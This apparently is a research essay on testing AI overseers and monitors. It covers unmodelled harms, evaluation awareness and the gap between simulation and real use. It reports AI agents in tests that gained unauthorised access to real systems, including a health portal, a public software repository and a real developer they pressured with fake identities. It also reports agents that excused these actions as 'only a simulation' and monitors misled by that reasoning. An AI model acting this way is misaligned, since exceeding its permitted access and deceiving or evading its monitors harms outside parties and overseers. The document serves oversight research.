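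Many of these effects also occur after the run ends. The wages go unpaid on Friday, the fire may start in winter, and customers misled once may ignore the next recall notice. Simulating a longer period reveals only effects that the testbed already has rules for.

### How omission can reverse a ranking

Suppose two overseers judge the same 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Sixty of these change the stored state in a way that the checks detect. The other 40 do harm only through effects that the simulation doesn't model, so the testbed labels them harmless. Overseer A might be a person who knows that customers act on safety advice, and overseer B might be a model trained on the testbed's labels.

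| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harms caught (of 60) | 54 | 57 |
| Unmodelled harms caught (of 40) | 36 | 0 |
| Harmless actions flagged (of 900) | 30 | 10 |
| **In the testbed** | | |
| Sensitivity | 54/60 = 90% | 57/60 = 95% |
| False alarms | 66/940 = 7.0% | 10/940 = 1.1% |
| **In reality** | | |
| Sensitivity | 90/100 = 90% | 57/100 = 57% |
| False alarms | 30/900 = 3.3% | 10/900 = 1.1% |

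The testbed counts A's 36 correct objections to unmodelled harms as false alarms, which increases A's false-alarm total from 30 to 66. B therefore appears better on both missed harms and false alarms, and a buyer would choose it however they weighed the two. In reality, A catches 33 more harms than B and raises 20 more false alarms, so A is the better choice unless a false alarm is at least 1.65 times as bad as a missed harm.

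The ranking can reverse even if unmodelled harms are much rarer. If they make up a share *u* of all harms, B's real sensitivity is 0.95 × (1 − *u*), while A's stays at 90%. A catches more harms than B once *u* passes about 5%. Nobody knows *u* for most testbeds, because harms that a testbed doesn't represent can't be counted in it. A larger test won't help, because these label errors, unlike random ones, fall on the same kinds of action every time.

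Training an overseer on such labels does more damage than using them to choose one. If training adds a point for each flagged action labelled harmful and subtracts one for each labelled harmless, A starts with 54 − 66 = −12 points. If A stops objecting to the 36 unmodelled harms, its score rises to 54 − 30 = 24. If the points were based on what really happens, the same change would lower A's score from 90 − 30 = 60 to 24. The training therefore rewards A for approving the misleading email.

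### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent was working in OpenAI's training and evaluation programme, but the portal was real.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

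The known changes to the server were small. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file. It reported no evidence that the agent had deleted data or accessed patient records or credentials. In a statement on 28 September, OpenAI still said that nobody's individual records had been accessed, but it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved (quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026).

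In a simulated copy of the portal, checks for altered or deleted records and for leaked patient data would have passed. A check for unauthorised access would have failed, so a well-designed testbed could have labelled the action harmful. However, the stored state would not have shown how large the consequences would be.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and commissioned a rapid review, then accepted all 18 of its recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, and the review suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and paused training and evaluation involving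 tool use for its most capable models. Policy experts told TimesLIVE that the breach could add to tensions with the United States and make public acceptance matter more when authorities decide on new data centres.

The agent's action was only one cause of this. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government was already preparing AI laws and that Albanese also objected to the delay in notification. The same access might have done OpenAI much less damage if the company had told the agency within a day. A testbed therefore can't assign a fixed amount of damage to such an action, because the damage depends partly on what people do afterwards.

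### Adding recipients and delayed events

One reply is to add the missing people to the simulation. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulator of everyday human behaviour, shows how this could work. After a simulated person acts, a judge decides whether the action succeeds and how it affects others. The simulator can then change those people's states, send them messages and schedule later events. In the heater example, it could simulate each of the 300 customers' reactions to the email and schedule a fire.

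The fire would then be in the stored state, where a check could find it, but the judge would have guessed that it happened. *E2SIM* also has each simulated person consider several courses of action, with outcomes from good to bad, and picks one at random, with each equally likely. How often bad outcomes occur in the simulation then depends on how many are on the list, which may have little to do with how often they occur in life.

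Simulated customers also differ from real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared their human participants with 31 language models playing the same customers. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

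*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

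Both studies concern customers talking to an agent, not people who receive a wrong message and act on it. Still, a patient, cooperative simulated recipient would probably make many harms look smaller. If the simulated customer writes back to check the heater's model number, the agent gets a chance to correct itself, which a real customer might never give it.

Delayed events are easier to simulate when the real process follows a known rule. *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in a set of everyday applications, with a clock that keeps running while the agent thinks. Designers can schedule events and checks, so they could check on a simulated Friday whether wages were paid. If a frozen bank account would have stopped the payment, the check would detect the failure only if someone had also programmed the bank's rule for freezing accounts.

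Simulated reactions are most useful for testing whether a conclusion depends on a guess. Researchers could score both overseers with 1%, 10% and 50% of customers acting on the email. If overseer A scores higher each time, they can choose between the two without knowing the true share.

### Irreversibility and unneeded access

Another approach is to penalise features of an action that often accompany hidden harm, such as irreversibility. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from calls that only read data to a class that includes every deliberate disclosure to an outsider. They say that exact restoration has three requirements: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. A testbed can check the first two from its own records, but the third depends on people and systems it leaves out, so designers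 have to assume whether it is met for each type of action.

Waghmare and Sufi tested their rules on 2,158 recorded runs from two agent benchmarks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have required it before 18. Their rules covered the other 11 only because they treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read any data.

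The improved rule triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. But that total is high, at more than one request for every five tool calls. A correct recall notice is as hard to undo as a false one, so irreversibility doesn't show whether anything is wrong with an action.

Using the proxy as a label can therefore restore the right ranking but make the scores badly wrong. Suppose the proxy marks all 40 unmodelled harms in the example with 1,000 actions, and 180 of the 900 harmless actions. Together with the 60 visible harms, that makes 280 actions labelled harmful. If false alarms are spread evenly, A flags 96 of the 280, or 34%, and B flags 59, or 21%. A again ranks above B, but its apparent sensitivity is far below the true 90%.

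An overseer can also exploit this label by blocking only the 220 actions marked by the proxy. It would score 79%, far above A's score, while catching 40 of the 100 real harms and blocking 180 harmless actions.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, measured how blocking irreversible actions affects agents' task scores. Their guardrail treats every external side effect as irreversible and refuses any action without a good enough way to reverse it. They tested six agent models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, and average scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. One small model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while one of the more capable models fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues point out that these scores don't directly measure prevented harm, so the guardrail may have improved safety in ways the benchmark couldn't detect,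 even where scores fell.

Unneeded access is a more selective proxy. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives an agent six tools for each task, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Two judges and human reviewers confirm that the ordinary tools are enough, so a program can flag any use of a higher-privilege tool without predicting its consequences. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often chose higher-privilege tools unnecessarily, especially after a temporary failure.

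This proxy suits the Medicare case, where the agent obtained access that its task didn't require. It would miss the cases of the heater email, the frozen account and the broken library, because those agents used only the access they needed.

### Expert labels and narrower claims

Experts can judge likely consequences that no program can compute. In *LPS-BENCH*, experts review the safety criteria for each of the 570 cases before the test. A language model then applies those criteria to the whole run, since an agent may make an unsafe decision that happens to end well. With a criterion such as "confirm the model number before giving safety advice", the language model would catch the heater email without a simulated fire.

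But experts need to agree on whose reactions to consider. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one of its authors reviewed the classes its draft registry gave to 148 tools, and only 75 of the ratings matched. Another 67 were higher and six were lower, partly because of different assumptions about who might observe an effect. The comparison is weak evidence about experts in general, because the reviewer approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, but it suggests that experts should receive a written list of assumptions, such as whether customers read their email.

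To compare two overseers, experts only need to label the actions that at least one overseer flagged and the testbed labels harmless. In the example, that is at most 76 of the 940 actions labeled harmless. If experts label these correctly, they will find the 36 harms that A caught but the testbed missed, and the comparison becomes 90 harms caught against 57. They still won't know either overseer's true sensitivity, because they haven't looked for harms that both overseers missed.

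The remaining reply is to make a weaker claim. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about real use should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on, and that the untested risks should be recorded alongside it. The testbed provides good evidence about the firm's own files and accounts but none about how people respond to an email. Its results can therefore support the claim that B catches 95% of the harms the testbed's checks detect, but not that B catches 95% of harmful actions.

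The narrower claim is accurate and takes no extra work, but making it does not by itself prevent any of the 40 hidden harms. It becomes useful when the operator limits B's job to the actions the claim covers. Suppose all the hidden harms come from messages to outsiders, payments to new suppliers and public releases, and all the visible ones come from other actions. The operator could send those three kinds of action to A and the rest to B. Together, A and B would catch 36 + 57 = 93 of the 100 harms, more than either would alone.

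## Agents that recognise a test and tests that reach real systems

An agent may notice that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. An overseer may then judge actions unlike those the agent would take in real work, even if the testbed records every important effect. An agent that suspects it is being graded may behave better than usual, while one that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse because it expects to harm no one.

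Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful payments in a month of ordinary use. It makes 20 of them by knowingly breaking a rule to finish its task, and the other 80 by mistake, such as by paying an invoice twice. The overseer catches 95% of the violations and 50% of the mistakes. The table compares the overseer's score in ordinary use with its score in two tests of the same length.

| | Violations | Mistakes | Caught | Sensitivity |
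|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 20 | 80 | 59 | 59% |
| Test, agent on its best behaviour | 0 | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Test, agent thinks nothing is real | 320 | 80 | 344 | 86% |

The overseer is equally good in all three rows, and every label is correct. Separate scores for violations and mistakes would show this. But the agent on its best behaviour commits no violations, so a test with that agent can't show how many the overseer would catch.

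### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

An agent that can recognise a test may not consider whether it is in one, and an agent that does consider this may not change its behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to recognise tests separately from its expression of that ability.

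To measure how well the model could recognise a test, the researchers had a second copy of it read each finished run and classify it as a test or as real use. The second copy classified 98.9 to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, depending on the type of evaluation, compared with 5.38% of real conversations with ChatGPT users. The evaluations ranged from maths questions to programming tasks and tests of misconduct. The second copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

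*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) had reported a weaker ability to recognise tests. The best model in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. The two studies used different material, so the gap between their results doesn't reflect progress alone. Designers can make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data.

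Williams and colleagues asked their detector a direct question, but nobody asks an agent such a question while it works. They therefore also searched the agent's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct. These statements appeared in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs from alignment evaluations and 0.018% of production conversations. Reasoning about how the agent was being overseen was much more common, appearing in 62 to 76% of the alignment runs. A testbed that discards only the runs whose reasoning states that they are tests would therefore keep many that contain reasoning about oversight.

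The detector mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. If an agent made the same mistakes and grew careless whenever it suspected a test, it would be careless in about one real conversation in 19.

None of these figures shows that recognising a test changes what an agent does. Williams and colleagues used a model to judge whether the agent's awareness affected its decisions, and the model's answer was yes more often for alignment evaluations than for runs built from real conversations. But an agent can mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. A stronger method is to change the evidence about whether the situation is real, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes. Researchers did this several times in 2026, after agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations.

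### The Anthropic incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The agents' task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

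In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

When an agent's actions reach a real system, the testbed's labels become wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the data from the fictional company, then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. The testbed stored nothing about the real company, so its checks would have labelled the deletion harmless and counted an overseer's objection as a false alarm.

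The agents reasoned differently about whether their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded it was inside a complete replica. It broke into another organisation's system, later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

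In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages. Early in the run, the agent had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the system's date was in 2026. When the outside systems installed the package, the agent took them for scripted characters.

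In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been misinformed. In September it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. One reason was a test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool response from the run separately. They judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions.

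Mythos 5's answers also changed with the audience. It acknowledged the possibility of real-world harm 13% of the time when Anthropic paused the run and asked about it, and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. An agent's statement that it thinks everything is simulated is therefore weak evidence of what it would conclude if asked under other conditions.

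### Whether the belief caused the attacks

Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, using an emulator for replays that lasted several turns. With Mythos 5, it added signs of a real system just before the agent committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the agent said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

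Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when a tool's response stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. It never went on to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real, so Anthropic also varied the evidence about permission. The table shows how often the agent then interacted with the company's system.

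| Added to the run | Any interaction | Changes, scans or attempts to get past access controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company is years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that access was forbidden had a large effect, while more evidence that the company was real had little. This suggests that a payments testbed should state in writing who may authorise what, since an agent that is unsure of its authority may behave differently from one whose employer has set clear limits.

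Whether the agent believed the situation was real mattered more for the research model. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the agent had recognised a real company and stopped, and it stopped again in only 5.5% of replays. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. However, words placed in an agent's reasoning may work partly as a suggestion about what to do, since even a neutral opening raised the share of replays in which it stopped to 14%.

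The research model also had no accepted way to give up. In another replay, Anthropic told the model it could end the task if the environment had failed. The model then always abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. Some of the harmful actions in a testbed may likewise come from tasks that the agent can neither complete nor leave. Those actions are useful for testing an overseer only if the agent will face such tasks in real use.

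### The UK institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July during a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. The agents therefore did not need a leak in the test's boundary to reach real systems. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press the developer to accept it, but the developer refused.

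At one point in its reasoning, the agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, but it still treated the developer as part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the run. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a written summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the agent submitted the code, then edited its summary to add up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. The agent then either continued for up to 50 turns,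 with an emulator replacing its tools, or answered questions about what it was doing.

After about four of the edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

If the agent had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the developer was real, supplying that evidence should have lowered the attack rate. The replay is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the agent would have behaved well had it known the facts. The justifications Mythos 5 gave are also evidence against it. For example, it often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though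 many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated.

The replay does not show that Mythos 5 believed it was harming a real person while it attacked. Its admission came in answer to a separate question, which an agent absorbed in a task may never ask itself. Depending on the model, 11 to 57% of the replays in which agents attacked included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

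The replay was also a simulation, so an agent that suspected this would have been right, regardless of what was in its edited summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra for this reason, but they can't rule out that the other agents suspected it without saying so.

The result also doesn't mean that beliefs never affect Mythos 5, since Anthropic's blunt message stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's message was in the latest tool response, while the institute's edits were in a long summary that the agent then worked from for many turns. In a separate test, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The agent stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it had come three turns earlier.

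In each of the institute's replays, the agent also started with an attack already under way. An agent that has spent hours on a plan may ignore facts that would have deterred it at the start. The choice of model seems to matter too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

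### The same agents in new simulations

Both organisations also tested agents from the start of new exercises in which a language model simulated the entire environment. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. The UK institute counted runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

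| Agent | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Anthropic's definition is broader, and the model playing its environment tried to provoke misconduct, so the rates were bound to differ. But the gap is large enough to concern anyone testing an overseer. With Opus 5 as the agent, an overseer would encounter a severely harmful action in about one run in three on the first test, and an attempted delivery in one run in a hundred on the second.

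The agents' suspicions also differed. In Anthropic's exercise, whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had described at least part of its environment as fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. The agents were right to suspect a simulation, and it is unclear how many of these actions they would have taken in real work.

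The institute found signs of the opposite distortion. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified the exercise as one 45% of the time when asked about its purpose. The newer Claude models were much more suspicious and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether those models are better behaved or merely better at noticing when they are being tested.

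In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't predict how an agent will act. Its behaviour probably also depends on whether it suspects that someone is judging its conduct or only that nobody can get hurt.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when an agent says that its environment is simulated, because some models also say this in real deployments. A testbed that labels actions by their effects already does this.

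### Overseers that accept the excuse

An agent that believes its environment is simulated can also mislead an overseer that reads its reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

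Hiding the reasoning would not always help. The same monitor would have caught the research model's attack, but probably only because the model's output identified the harm. The tool calls and results alone showed little sign that anyone had been hurt.

Anthropic also tested the guardrail from its coding tool, Claude Code. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the guardrail was instructed to allow. Many of the actions were legitimate parts of the exercise, so these figures are not sensitivities. But they show how much a guardrail's behaviour can vary between agents that all ended up inside somebody else's systems.

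An agent in a testbed can truthfully excuse a harmful action by saying "this is only a simulation", and an overseer that accepts the excuse will approve the action. If the excuse never comes up in testing, the overseer may look more robust than it is. Designers can measure the excuse's effect by having the overseer judge the same actions with and without the agent's reasoning, as Anthropic did.

### Keeping tests contained

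Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access. Since then it has introduced monitors that halt a run when an agent probes the barrier or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no solution inside the permitted network.

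The UK institute no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). iTnews reports that the institute is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts. In July, the institute's staff shut down the runs within about an hour of a security alert, but testing had begun three days earlier. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states the principle behind these changes, which is that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the agent behaves as expected.

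*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes two layers of containment. Researchers may relax safeguards in the inner layer to see what an agent does. The outer layer stays closed, and neither the agent nor any model helping with the test can alter it. A separate verifier checks that the restrictions work and repeats the check whenever the configuration changes. In Anthropic's incidents, some agents reached the internet through the machines they were supposed to attack, so a check of the agent's own machine would have missed that route.

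Stopping the agent may not stop everything it has started. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The shutdown procedure therefore needs a record of every program, scheduled job and delegated task, and has to disable any trigger like this one before stopping the agent.

Lu also recommends collecting evidence through a one-way channel, so that nothing the monitor finds gets back to the agent and reveals that someone is watching. A guardrail can't be hidden this way, because the agent notices when it blocks an action. This does little harm to a test if the same guardrail will block actions in deployment too.

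Tighter containment can make a test easier to recognise. Being unable to load an ordinary website gives an agent a clue that its world is artificial, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. This trade-off is easier to settle for most tests of overseers than for cybersecurity tests. For example, an agent that pays invoices needs a bank, a mailbox and a few suppliers' websites, all of which designers can imitate inside a closed environment. If an agent escapes that environment, designers should exclude the run from the overseer's score, because the stored state no longer contains everything the agent changed.

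## Checking a testbed against real use

A testbed that contains its agents securely may still give an overseer the wrong score, and the way to find out is to compare it with the real system. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take a definition from robotics for this comparison. They score a system *π* with the same measure in simulation (*ψ*ₛ) and in reality (*ψ*ᵣ), then subtract:

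*G*(*π*) = *ψ*ₛ(*π*) − *ψ*ᵣ(*π*)

They had agents in mind, but *π* can also be an overseer, and the measure can be its sensitivity. An overseer that catches 92% of harmful payments in a testbed and 80% at the firm has a gap of 12 percentage points.

Hardly anyone measures this gap. Li and colleagues report that none of the 40 benchmarks they surveyed had been validated against data on real incidents. This table lists tests of realism roughly from weakest to strongest, and claims of realism usually rest on one of the weaker ones.

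| Test | How researchers check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks real | People or a model try to tell simulated runs from real ones | A plausible reply may report the wrong balance |
| Reproduces state changes | The same action runs in both systems, and a program compares the changes | Effects outside the stored state are missing from both lists |
| Preserves rankings | Several overseers judge the same actions in both systems | Every score may be 20 points too high |
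| Predicts real rates | Researchers forecast a rate, then measure it | Errors may have cancelled out |

EnvSimBench is a test of state changes, although the programmed tools it uses as its standard are simulations too.

A testbed can preserve rankings without predicting rates because a shared error drops out of the comparison. For overseers A and B:

*ψ*ᵣ(A) − *ψ*ᵣ(B) = [*ψ*ₛ(A) − *ψ*ₛ(B)] − [*G*(A) − *G*(B)]

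If the gaps are equal, A's lead over B is the same in real use as in the testbed. If A's gap exceeds B's by more than that lead, the ranking reverses.

### Forecasting how often models misbehave

Williams and colleagues attempted the hardest of these tests with OpenAI's models. They took conversations between users and an already released model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used a grading model to check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and took the share of replies containing each kind as their forecast of its rate in real use. Once the newer model was released, they measured the actual rates with the same grader. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

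Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100, which suits rates that ranged from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. But the correlation would be the same if every forecast were ten times higher, so it mainly shows that the simulation separated common misbehaviour from rare.

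The table gives four of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Real rate, previous model | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it believes are false | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
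| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simplest forecast is that the new model's rate will be the same as the previous model's. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Simulation therefore seems most useful when an agent's behaviour is about to change a lot. For an agent that has barely changed, the firm's recent records may be a better guide.

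In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low, an error large enough to matter to anyone deciding whether to use an overseer. At the forecast rate, an overseer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each case it caught, compared with about 160 at the real rate.

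To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own release. The error in the forecast then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate)

The first factor is the context error, which arises because people had different conversations with the older model. The second is the environment error, which arises when the model and the source of the conversations are the same but the surroundings, such as the tools, are simulated. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since corrected, between the software that generated their replies and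 the software used in production.

The split is worth copying because the two factors can cancel each other out. If the context halves a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right, but fixing only one of these faults will make it wrong.

Even a successful forecast can miss misbehaviour, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the "real" rate, and anything it never detects is missing from both. Very rare failures are also hard to forecast. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

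Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still small enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, at least for chat.

All of these results concern how often models misbehave. They help to estimate the base rate an overseer will face, but the study did not measure how much of the misbehaviour an overseer would catch.

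### Simulated tools that pass for real ones

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because their tools' replies depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues worked on this with about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model imitated the tools, as in ToolEmu, but it had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical call
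- a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in a container where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

A second model, the discriminator, then received the shared beginning of a run and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

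That result shows that the simulated runs were plausible, but not that their consequences were correct. Suppose a clean-up command would really delete 41 files, including a customer list, but the simulated tool reports that it deleted 14 old logs. The false report would be as plausible as a true one. An overseer that objected to the command would be right, but the testbed would record a false alarm. The simulator and the discriminator were also built on the same model, GPT-5.4, so they may make the same mistakes about how tools behave.

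In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in its real runs and when it repeated them with simulated tools. This is better evidence because it compares rates of misbehavior instead of appearances, though it again covers agents and not overseers.

The copy of the code is probably the most useful aid for testing an overseer, because commands run inside it change real files and a program can list the changes. The available aids help much less with payments and emails. Read-only access can show the balance before a transfer, but the simulator can only predict what the transfer would do. The original run also becomes less useful once the agent departs from it, which happens whenever an overseer blocks a step.

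### Rankings from different benchmarks

Without a real system for comparison, researchers can at least check whether different testbeds rank the same agents similarly. Li and colleagues compared four benchmarks and found little agreement between their rankings. The agreement score (Kendall's *W*) was 0.10, and random rankings would score at least that high 94% of the time.

The table shows the rate of unsafe behaviour for four of the 12 models. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target.

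| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Some disagreement is reasonable, since an agent that refuses to help a criminal may still follow a planted instruction. But the comparison is weaker than one between four full rankings. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it can't rank those ten against each other. On AgentHarm, each model had 50 cases, so a score of 4% has a 95% interval from 1 to 13%, and most of the models' intervals overlap.

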